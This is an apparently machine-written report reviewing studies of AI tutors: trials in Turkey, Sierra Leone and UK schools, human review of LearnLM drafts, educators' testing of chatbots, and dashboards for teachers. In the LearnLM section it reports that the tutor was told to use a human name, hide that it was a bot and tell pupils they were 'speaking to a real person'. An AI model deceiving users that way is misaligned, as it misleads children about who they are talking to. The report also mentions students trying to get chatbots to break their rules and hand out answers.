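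The table compares each kind of user with the students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | First essay | Unaided essay a week later | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| To do the work | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later their lead was gone. This doesn't show that delegating the essay stopped them from learning, because the researchers randomised only who could use AI, and the students chose how to use it. Students who handed over the whole essay may have been tired or uninterested in carbon capture, and might have remembered little anyway. A fair comparison would be with students in the group without AI who would have delegated if allowed, but nobody knows which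 students those are.

The group also contains only six or seven people. Roughly half of the 211 students had access to AI, about 70% of those used it, and the group is 9% of those users. Contractor and Reyes rightly call these results descriptive.

Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use give better evidence, and Contractor and Reyes list six. In four of them, steering students away from delegation raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the Turkish experiment, one of the four, students with the hint-giving chatbot scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with the plain one. In one of the other two experiments, a more structured tutor was no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. How students use a chatbot probably does affect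 what they learn, but these experiments are stronger evidence of that than the Middlebury logs.

### The Sierra Leone trial

The Middlebury students used AI for half an hour, but *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a longer trial, which Google and Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. It enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8. Half of the classes, chosen at random, continued with ordinary lessons. In the other half, teachers were told to use Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's chatbot Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

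Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.027 to 0.488), partly because the researchers randomised 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual pupils. A separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

Google and Fab AI equate this gain, made over eight weeks, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The benchmark they use implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so even a moderate effect equals more than a year of progress.

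Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. On that estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

The researchers also analysed all 7,421 conversations. Pupils focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of them. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%. The Turkish students used their plain chatbot very differently. The researchers have not yet linked particular conversations to test scores, but they plan to in future trials. Because two pupils shared each device, it would also be hard to tell from a transcript which of them did the thinking.

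The trial measured the combined effect of Gemini, shared devices, pair work and class discussion. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain. It is unclear how much pupils would have gained from the same lesson plan with a good worksheet instead of Gemini.

### AI tutors compared with human tutors

*StudentBench* compares AI tutoring with human tutoring and with no tutoring. In summer 2026, 2,383 students took a 27-question test on either the math (Quantitative) or the language (Verbal) part of the GRE. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an hour of text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour of live video with a human tutor, or an hour of educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Afterwards, the students took a second test with new questions.

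Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about one and a half to two extra correct answers. Students with an AI tutor improved by 0.58 percentage points less than those with a human tutor.

The researchers used an equivalence test because a small difference like this does not alone show that two kinds of tutoring are equally good. They counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 4.09 points of zero. The interval ran from −2.18 to 1.03, which met this criterion. When tested separately, the Quantitative part also met it but the Verbal part did not, and students with human tutors had higher average gains in all three Verbal topics.

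AI tutoring was far cheaper than human tutoring. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost about seven cents per session, while the reference rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour. Gemma also passed the equivalence test on its own, but the researchers ran this test for each AI tutor without adjusting for the number of tests, so one pass is weaker evidence than the overall result. Students took the final test right after the tutoring, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later.

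### The Socratic error-correction experiment

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested what a chatbot should do after a mistake. Their participants were 400 American adults who had failed a question about setting up an equation for a fence. Each then worked on three new fence problems and received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random:

- the correct equation
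- the correct equation with a standard explanation
- the same, plus an AI-written explanation of the participant's own error
- a chat with an AI tutor, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, that asked guiding questions and withheld the answer (Socratic tutoring)

One published chat shows how the tutoring worked. In the problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked about a yard with no gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y = 500. When asked how the gate changes this, the participant explained that the side with the gate wasn't needed, so one x should be removed. This explanation revealed the mistaken assumption that the gate takes up the whole side. The tutor asked whether it did, and the participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

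Participants reached a correct equation in this way after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than participants who had only read explanations (p = 0.048), but they did no better on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Explanations of a participant's own error were not measurably better than standard ones, even though explaining an error is the easier task for a chatbot.

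Asher and colleagues had predicted that Socratic tutoring would bring no benefit, which makes the positive result a little more convincing. But the tutoring took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven for the other kinds of feedback. Participants might have learned as much from six more minutes of ordinary practice, which the experiment didn't test.

### What happens between a chat and a test score?

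A trial can show that students learned more without showing which part of the tutoring helped. A good AI tutor would infer from a student's messages what the student may have misunderstood, then choose its next step accordingly, such as asking a question that distinguishes between two likely misconceptions. The student's reply would give it new evidence, and a later test would show whether the student had learned. Each of these steps can fail. For example, the tutor may misread the student, or identify the right misconception but still give the same explanation it gives everyone.

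*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the tutoring loop and checks which parts of it appear in 88 studies of tutors built on language models.

| What the study includes | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An assessment of the quality of the teaching | 77 |
| An explicit teaching strategy | 62 |
| Some later result, such as solving the task | 34 |
| An estimate of what the learner knows | 20 |
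| A next step that depends on that estimate | 14 |
| A strategy, an estimate, a step based on it and a later result | 9 |
| A direct measure of human learning | 10 |
| A test of transfer to new material or of delayed memory | 1 |

Most of the studies therefore show that a tutor's messages look like good teaching, but few show that anyone learned from them. Adak and colleagues point out that some of the 88 studies weren't designed to measure learning because they deal with a single component, such as a simulated student. But even among the 62 with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured human learning. The nine that connect the steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the later result could be success on a task with the tutor still available.

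Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach under some conditions. Their search ended in August 2026, before *StudentBench* and the Socratic experiment appeared. The Socratic experiment links some of what happened in the chats to test scores, because its chats record whether each participant resolved an error. Among participants who had solved the same number of problems at the first attempt, those who resolved more of their errors scored higher on the practised skills, by about 0.41 standard deviations per error. Resolving errors wasn't randomly assigned, so quicker learners may simply have resolved more errors and done better on the test.

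### Why do the results differ?

Whether students learn more or less depends partly on the task. In Turkey, students practised the same skill that the exam tested, so a student who copied an answer missed practice for the exam. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, and students who spent less time writing could spend more time reading. The Middlebury result might have been worse if the researchers had measured whether students became better writers over a year.

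The time students spend also matters. Middlebury students worked for a fixed period, but at home a student can use a chatbot to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same on the exam.

Tool design probably explains much of the difference between the two Turkish chatbots, which ran on the same model. The designs differed in more than whether they withheld answers, because the hint-giving version also had the correct solutions. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested maths practice that required three correct answers in a row. The requirement led more students to reach three in a row but did not by itself improve their results on a later test. Later results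 were most encouraging when AI help was built into this kind of practice, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

The models also improved, from GPT-4 in Turkey to Gemini 3.0 Pro in the last weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. These experiments don't show how much this affected the results, because the pupils, lessons and tests also differed between experiments.

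The measured effect of studying with a chatbot can depend heavily on the comparison group. In *StudentBench*, students' improvement was about 0.38 standard deviations higher with AI tutoring than with unrelated videos, but about 0.04 lower than with human tutors. The LearnLM trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), also used human tutors as the comparison. Students solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic with AI support and 60.7% with human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) compares human tutors who had an AI adviser with human tutors who didn't.

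Some trials of AI tutors compare students who all have the chatbot, so they don't test whether it helps. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the participants were high school students in Taipei who all had the same chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose for them. Any difference between their scores is due to the choice of problems.

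### Many students barely use an optional tutor

Many students who have an AI tutor rarely use it, although copying is a risk for those who use a chatbot a lot. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students practised maths on Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions and could ask Khanmigo for help, which it gave without revealing answers. Almost all (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. According to Asher and colleagues, only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

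Students in the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, roughly what other research has found for Khan Academy practice without AI. According to Chalkbeat, the comparison group used other digital maths programs and had small-group lessons with a teacher, so the trial can't show how much Khanmigo contributed. Students used it so little that it can hardly have contributed much.

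Use was even lower in a study by a Stanford research centre. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutoring program, but those in one district averaged about two minutes a week and those in another about five, according to LA School Report.

In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours. The researchers had expected far less, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often about 5%. The most likely reason is that teachers made Gemini part of the lesson, so pupils did not have to decide to open it.

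Low use also matters when interpreting a trial's headline result, which in most trials is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, including those who ignored it. At Middlebury, this average was 0.28 standard deviations on the first test, but the estimated effect on students who used AI because they were allowed to was 0.41. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs the lower figure, unless it can get more students to use the tool than the researchers did.

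Transcripts from an optional tutor leave out many of the mistakes students make. The median Khanmigo user wrote nothing to the tutor in about five of every six sessions that contained a mistake, so those mistakes appear in the exercise results but not in any conversation. Asher and colleagues avoided this problem by opening a chat automatically after every answer.

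## What happens when a human checks the chatbot before students see its answers?

In message-level supervision, a human approves, edits or replaces each AI message before the student sees it. In the decimals transcript, a tutor could have removed the false rule from turn 2 and kept the right answer. A teacher who reads the transcript later finds the rule after the student has already used it.

Google and Eedi tried this arrangement in five UK secondary schools from 13 May to 30 June 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). The 165 pupils were 13 to 15 years old, and the 17 tutors were qualified teachers. The AI tutor, LearnLM, was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training in how to teach.

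### How the supervision worked

The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive only pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. For the second group, a session went like this:

1. A pupil gets the first question of a short unit wrong, and the platform alerts the tutors on call.
2. A tutor opens a session. The platform decides at random whether the tutor writes every message alone or supervises LearnLM.
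3. In a supervised session, the platform sends LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer, the correct solution and the misconception behind the pupil's choice. It also instructs LearnLM to ask short guiding questions and not to give the answer.
4. LearnLM drafts a message. The tutor approves it, edits it or writes a new one, until the tutor would be happy to send it as their own.
5. The pupil sees only the final version. Each reply leads to a new draft, until the pupil goes back to try the question again.

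Eedi's wrong options already point to misconceptions, so LearnLM did not have to diagnose them, a task at which Jeong and colleagues' novice tutors did badly. The LearnLM trial's researchers say it offers little evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where questions rarely have one right answer and three well-understood wrong ones.

Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session. They had learned before the trial that their tutors might use AI, but LearnLM had instructions to use a human first name and not to reveal that it was a bot. One sample reply reminded rude pupils that they were "speaking to a real person". That is at least partly true when a tutor approves every message, but it would be false if a school used the same instructions without a tutor.

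### What did the tutors change?

The tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The trial's headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Half of the changes affected 59 characters or fewer.

The researchers measured the size of a change by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Deleting an emoji can count as a distance of 1, and so does replacing a 2 with a 3. LearnLM drafted one message asking whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor corrected the 2 to a 3. The 76.4% therefore includes at least one draft with a mathematical error.

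Most changes had less to do with mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted them by purpose, and researchers and two tutors checked its labels. The most common purpose was pacing (44.3%), which usually meant letting a pupil move on after a correct answer. In one case, LearnLM asked a pupil who had picked the right option to explain why it was right, and the tutor replaced the question with a short explanation. All five tutors the researchers interviewed said LearnLM's questions could go on too long. One described pupils who insisted they understood and asked to leave.

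These changes probably stopped some pupils from giving up. But "Why is that right?" is the question most likely to reveal that a pupil got the right answer for the wrong reason. Skipping it can leave the pupil believing a false rule, and gives a teacher who later reads the transcript less evidence of the pupil's reasoning.

Another 19.5% of the changes concerned tone. Tutors removed emojis they found fake and greeted pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. The paper's main text presents pacing and tone as the two main reasons for changes, but according to its appendix, factual or contextual clarity (33.6%) was a more common reason than tone. Many of the clarity changes must have concerned wording rather than factual accuracy. In the published example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor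 instead asked how many students were in the class.

### Did pupils learn as much?

The table shows how often pupils answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| What the pupil got right | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
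| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning because pupils had just discussed that question with a tutor. The last row is a better test because the question was new and pupils answered it without help. They did 5.5 percentage points better after sessions with LearnLM than after sessions with a tutor alone, but the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no difference or a small loss. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. They included only pupils who started the next topic on the same day, so the result doesn't measure what pupils remembered later.

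The interval may also be too narrow. It is based on 328 supervised sessions and 376 sessions with a tutor alone, all from at most 74 pupils, and sessions with the same pupil tend to have similar results. As the paper describes it, the analysis adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but not for this remaining similarity.

The comparison with hints probably makes tutoring look slightly better than it is. When a pupil cancelled a session before it began, the platform gave a hint instead, and the researchers counted the session as a hint. Pupils who cancel may be in a hurry and do worse with any kind of help.

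On the other hand, the trial may understate what LearnLM contributed, because the same tutors worked in both kinds of session. Three of the five interviewed tutors said they learned something about teaching from the drafts. One had previously tried to identify each misconception herself, but during the trial she saw LearnLM ask pupils why they had chosen their answer. If tutors also asked such questions in the sessions they ran alone, those sessions improved too.

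Every pupil who used LearnLM had a tutor checking its messages, so the trial compares tutors with and without AI drafts and can't show how much the checking helped. Without a tutor, more pupils might have given up in frustration, or LearnLM might have done about as well at a fraction of the cost.

Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger second trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, but it will not answer this question either because a human reviews every message in both groups that use AI. The trial does fix other weaknesses of the first, which produced what Eedi calls "signposts, not conclusions". According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays with one kind of help throughout and takes a standardised maths test before and after. In one of the AI groups, the model also receives the pupil's past performance and misconceptions.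 Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them yet.

### Were there only five errors?

The trial recorded no harmful content and five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. Besides the wrong common factor, LearnLM put Chinese characters into an English sentence, mentioned three numbers where there were two, and twice got the pupil's own answer wrong.

The 0.1% error rate is meaningful only if someone checked all 3,617 drafts for errors, and the paper's account of the review suggests that nobody did. One passage mentions an audit of all the drafts, but in the steps that follow, the researchers merely count the approved drafts, and the tutors review pairs of original and edited messages. The appendix also describes the search for errors as part of coding the modified drafts. All five errors come from drafts that a tutor had changed during the trial.

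The review therefore found five errors in 926 drafts (0.5%), and the other 2,691 seem to have had no second reader. If a tutor had approved turn 2 of the decimals transcript after checking only that 0.4 is indeed bigger, the false rule would have reached the pupil without being counted as an error. Because the count includes only errors that supervision caught, 0.1% (five of all 3,617 drafts) is a minimum for LearnLM's error rate and does not measure how many errors reached pupils. Likewise, the finding of no harmful content means only that supervision caught none.

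The true rate may still be low. If 1% of the approved drafts contained an error, about 27 errors would have reached pupils, and the total would be 32 in 3,617, or 0.9%. To narrow this down, a new reader could check 300 approved drafts chosen at random. If they found no errors, the rate among approved drafts would very likely be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain at least one error about 95% of the time.

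Google made the model, Eedi made the platform, and their staff ran the trial and the review. Both companies have an interest in a low error count. To their credit, they published LearnLM's instructions, all five errors and enough detail about the review to reveal the gap in it.

### What does a high approval rate show?

Tutors may approve most drafts because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading them closely. The share of drafts they change depends on three quantities, none of which the trial measured:

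$$\text{share changed} = qd + (1 - q)f$$

Here $q$ is the share of drafts that need a change, $d$ is the share of those that the tutor fixes, and $f$ is the share of good drafts that the tutor changes anyway. The tutors changed 25.6% of drafts. That would happen if 25.6% needed a change and the tutors fixed all of those and only those. It would also happen if 40% needed a change and the tutors fixed half of those but also changed about 9% of the good drafts. A fifth of all drafts would then reach pupils with a flaw.

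The changes, which include a correction to a single digit in the middle of a friendly sentence, show that the tutors weren't approving everything automatically. To find out how often tutors pay attention, researchers could plant errors in the drafts, as Li and colleagues did with their statistics chatbot, and count how many the tutors catch. Having adults play the pupils would make this safe. It would also help to know how long tutors spent on each draft, and whether they approved more as the weeks went by. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 during the trial, and one said she had come to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. Neither fact proves that anyone checked less carefully, but growing trust is a good reason to measure how carefully tutors check.

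Careful checking also works against the main economic reason for using AI drafts, which is to let each tutor help more pupils. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked normally and six others played pupils. New conversations started every minute until the working tutor couldn't cope.

| | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
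| Minutes per conversation | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Conversations per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per conversation | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervising tutors could handle more conversations at once, but each conversation took longer, so the cost fell by only 14%. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny per conversation, so nearly all further savings would have to come from the tutor's time. Tutors would have to read drafts faster or supervise more pupils at once, and both would probably make errors easier to miss.

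### When the tutor leads and the AI suggests

With Tutor CoPilot, the human tutor types the messages and can press a button to ask the AI for help. The system then removes names from the ten most recent messages, sends the messages to GPT-4, and shows the tutor three suggested replies. Each reply is based on a different teaching strategy, such as simplifying the question or showing a similar problem. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another, pick a different strategy or ignore them all.

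Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* points out that a tutor supervising LearnLM gets only one suggested reply. A tutor who gets three suggestions has to choose among them, but can still pick the friendliest without checking its maths. That tutor also starts from their own idea of what to write, so a wrong suggestion reaches the pupil only if the tutor asks for help, picks that suggestion and sends it.

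The trial in *Tutor CoPilot* ran from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors from an American company, FEV Tutor, and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. The researchers randomly chose which tutors could use the tool. Pupils whose tutors had access passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. Tutors used the tool in about 30% of the sessions where it was available. If access made a difference only when tutors used the tool, the gain in those sessions was about 14 percentage points.

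Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors seemed to benefit most, with a pass rate of 65% instead of 56%, but the difference between the effects for low-rated and high-rated tutors was small enough to be due to chance. A larger benefit for pupils of low-rated tutors is plausible, since the suggestions were based on how experienced teachers think through a pupil's mistake.

Tutors with access were also somewhat more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. The odds that a given message did so were 10% higher, but only about 3% of messages asked for an explanation, so the difference is roughly three extra requests per thousand messages. Stanford SCALE describes it as 10 percentage points, which is far too high.

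The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting one because pupils often changed tutors between sessions and most had little contact with tutors who had the tool. One of the researchers worked part-time for FEV Tutor, building the tool into its platform.

Better results at the end of a session don't show how reliably tutors rejected bad suggestions. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" and had to simplify them for young pupils, so these tutors were reading with the pupil in mind. A false rule in simple language would be harder to notice than language that is too advanced, and inexperienced tutors, who have the most to gain from the tool, may be more likely to miss it.

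### Testing a chatbot before release

Both arrangements need a tutor for every few conversations. At 3.5 conversations per tutor, a class of 30 students all chatting at once would need about nine tutors. A teacher alone with a class can realistically only test the chatbot beforehand or read the conversations later.

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared educators' tests of their own chatbots with what happened after release. The 87 educators, all in higher education, built 214 chatbots on Playlab as part of an online course about AI. The dataset has 17,407 messages. It includes 713 conversations in which educators tried out their own chatbots and 902 that students and other end users had with the 36 chatbots that reached them. The dataset appears to overlap heavily with *EduWild*, so the two studies shouldn't count as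 independent evidence of how often such chatbots fail.

Educators had at least one test conversation with 83% of the chatbots, though for 61% of these, all the testing took place on a single day. The median educator held three test conversations. Educators repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the chatbots, and tested 39% more casually, with messages such as "teach me something".

Xiao and colleagues then listed the ways people used each released chatbot and checked whether the educator who built it had tried them first. They separated desired use from what they called adversarial use, which includes asking for the answer, asking the chatbot to write an assignment, trying to get around its instructions, and trying to hide the use of AI. The educators had tried 91% of the desired uses that later occurred but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones (26%). End users asked eight of the chatbots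 for answers, but the educators had tried this on only two of them.

Giving away the answer made up 38% of the failures in end users' conversations, compared with 4% in the educators' tests. In 92% of these end-user cases, the educators had anticipated the problem and instructed the chatbot not to give direct answers. But most of them had never tried to make the chatbot break that rule.

Chatbots that educators tested more did not fail less often. The correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, close to zero. With only 36 chatbots, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, and educators may test more when a chatbot fails. Playlab also doesn't keep earlier versions of a chatbot's instructions, so Xiao and colleagues could not easily see whether a test had led to a repair. They suggest that educators tested the wrong things, which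 seems likely. An expert in the subject naturally plays a cooperative student, and repeating that kind of test reveals little new.

One recommendation is to run at least one test conversation for each kind of adversarial use. If the chatbot fails, the educator should change its instructions and repeat the test. An educator can test how the chatbot handles students' mistakes in the same way, although experts may forget to, since they have to type something they know is false. For a chatbot about decimals, the educator could send turn 1 of the decimals transcript, check both the verdict and the reason in the reply, and then push back.

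One test conversation is rarely enough to find a fault. If a fault appears in a tenth of conversations, as incorrect content did in *EduWild*, one test conversation would miss it 90% of the time, and ten would miss it about 35% of the time.

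## Can teachers review the conversations of a whole class?

A teacher with 120 students who spends three minutes on each conversation needs six hours to read the chats from one assignment. Most teachers don't have that much time, so they have to read only some of the chats, wait for a program to alert them to a problem, or rely on AI-written summaries and lists of common questions.

Reading a conversation may take more than three minutes. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,479 conversations from schools in Washington State. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some very long ones raised the average to 23.3, and a teacher's total reading time depends on the average. Suppose half of the messages come from the chatbot and have 141 words each, and the other half come from the student and have nine, the median lengths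 in Liu and colleagues' *EduWild* study. The average conversation would then have about 1,750 words and take seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. For 120 students, that comes to more than 14 hours. A typical *EduWild* conversation was much shorter and would take under two minutes to read.

Reading the chats during the lesson is no easier. Yoo, Jin and Kim (2025), in *How Do Teachers Create Pedagogical Chatbots?*, interviewed seven South Korean teachers, three of whom had already built chatbots for schools. These teachers wanted to follow conversations live, but had to open each student's history separately and decide when to step in while running the class.

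### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to save time is to read fewer conversations. At three minutes each, reading 12 of 120 chats takes 36 minutes. If a quarter of the students have the same misconception and it shows in their chats, a random sample of 12 has only about a 3% chance of missing it. A sample is therefore a good basis for deciding what to teach again.

Reading a sample of chats is a poor way to find every student who needs help. If the chatbot made an error in 12 of the 120 chats, there is a 26% chance that the sample includes none of them. On average, it would include about one, and the teacher would not know about the rest.

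The selection also has to be random. A teacher who reads only the longest chats, or only those of students who usually struggle, may learn a lot about those students but can't tell how common a problem is in the class.

### Live alerts

*ClassAid* is a system for programming lessons that combines a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, with a live dashboard for the instructor. The instructor can set the chatbot to give hints, give code, choose between the two, or stay silent. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClassAid*, describe three alerts, each with a fixed rule:

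- The chatbot, when choosing for itself, has given a student code-based help three times in a row.
- A student has clicked "dislike" on three of the chatbot's messages during one task.
- A student has finished a task in under three minutes.

These rules can flag a student who relies too much on the chatbot, is unhappy with it or is rushing. None of them checks whether the chatbot was right. The second rule could catch some errors, but only if the student notices them and clicks the button three times.

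Zhang and colleagues tried the system with 54 graduate students in a data visualisation course, who had 50 minutes for two tasks. There were 15 alerts, and the instructor and two teaching assistants dealt with 12 of them. But the instructor also looked through the logs of 46 students, often because the students kept asking for answers, had problems with their code or were scoring poorly, so the alerts can't have saved much reading. A schoolteacher would usually have to do the same work without two assistants.

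The chatbot sent 1,107 messages during the session, and students clicked "dislike" 24 times. Two instructors later rated 548 responses to about half of the students' questions. One judged 10 of them mostly incorrect, and the other judged eight mostly incorrect. If the messages students saw were mostly incorrect at the same rate, there were roughly 16 to 20 such messages in the session, and no alert was designed to find them.

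The dashboard was more helpful for a problem that affected many students. It grouped the errors in their code, and the instructor saw that many had trouble with a concept called "scheme", which the introduction to the lesson had left out. She then explained it to the whole class. Finding this pattern did not require judging whether any particular message was true.

#### If an alert looked for chatbot errors

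Another kind of alert could use a language model to check the chatbot's messages for mistakes. Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose 10% of chats contain a chatbot error, close to the 10.1% with incorrect content in *EduWild*. The alert catches 80% of these chats, but it also goes off for 10% of the chats without an error. In 1,000 chats, the result would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
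| Chatbot error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No chatbot error | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alerts, or 47%, are right. The alert system classifies most chats correctly, but there are nine times as many chats without an error as with one, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of the error-free chats produces many false alarms.

For 120 students, the teacher would get about 20 alerts, and nine or ten would be correct. Reading those 20 chats would take an hour, compared with six hours for all 120. The teacher would still miss two or three chats that contain an error.

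The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 2% of chats contained an error, 14% of the alerts would be right. If 10% of chats contained an error but the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 2%, the share would be 82%. A school choosing such a system should therefore ask about false alarms and missed errors separately. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because the hypothetical alert labels 89% of chats correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would get 90% right.

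*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well programs judge tutoring. In a competition, more than 50 teams used programs to rate AI tutors' replies to students' mistakes, and the organisers compared the ratings with human ones. The best score was 71.8 for judging whether a tutor had identified the mistake and 58.3 for judging whether it gave good guidance.

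These are macro F1 scores. A category's F1 score combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over all categories. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hypothetical alert would score about 76. The comparison is rough because the competition used three categories instead of two, but it shows that a program can get a respectable score even when more than half of its alerts are wrong. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than the 2025 programs.

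### Summaries in the Colleague AI pilot

Conversation summaries give a teacher an idea of every chat without reading any in full. Colleague AI, a classroom platform, offers these summaries along with Student Growth Insights, which combines many chats into reports on a student or a class. The class reports list common questions and recurring themes. Teachers can also open the full chats.

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of the platform in spring 2025 with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12. The teachers came from four public school districts and one independent school in Washington State. The 1,479 conversations mentioned earlier come from the same pilot, though the later study counts 878 students.

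The teachers rated more than 140 conversation summaries for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. On each criterion, they could say the summary needed no changes, had minor issues or had several problems. Half of the summaries needed no changes on any of the five, and only four had several problems on more than one criterion.

The summaries did best on clarity, with 90% needing no changes, but only about two thirds needed none for accuracy. Teachers therefore can't assume that a clearly written summary is correct. Summaries were less informative when students wrote very little or went off topic. They were also weak at representing students' frustration with the chatbot.

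Thirteen teachers evaluated the combined reports. The table gives every teacher equal weight, however many reports they rated.

| Teachers' judgement | Class reports (15 ratings) | Student reports (124 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely accurate | 53% | 66% |
| Mostly or completely matched the teacher's own view | 72% | 64% |
| Captured only a small part of what the teacher knew | 22% | 16% |

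The pilot report states that all respondents found the class reports factually accurate, but that count includes the 47% who called them only "partly accurate". With just 15 ratings, the difference between class and student reports could easily be due to chance.

Teachers found the lists of common questions the most helpful part. A list can help a teacher plan the next lesson even if it miscounts a few questions, but a mistake in a report on one student may lead the teacher to treat that student wrongly.

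The reports tended to misjudge curious students who used their chats mainly to test what the AI could do, describing them as less engaged and in need of extra academic support. Their teachers recognised the mistake because they knew the students, but a new teacher, or an administrator with access to the dashboard, might well have believed the description.

Four of the nine people who wrote the pilot report work for Colleague AI, and the teachers were helping to design the product while they evaluated it. The ratings are the teachers' opinions, and nobody independently checked the summaries against the chats. The pilot also didn't measure whether students learned more when teachers had the reports. The report's claim that the lists of common questions saved teachers hours of scanning is also based on what teachers said. Newer models probably write more accurate summaries than the models of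 spring 2025, though a school would need new ratings to know by how much.

### MRDash: summaries without the chats

On Colleague AI, a teacher who doubts a summary can open the conversation. *MRDash*, a prototype from Japan described in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026), hides the conversations from instructors by default. Its designers chose this because few instructors can read every chat, and students may ask fewer questions if they know someone will read their chats.

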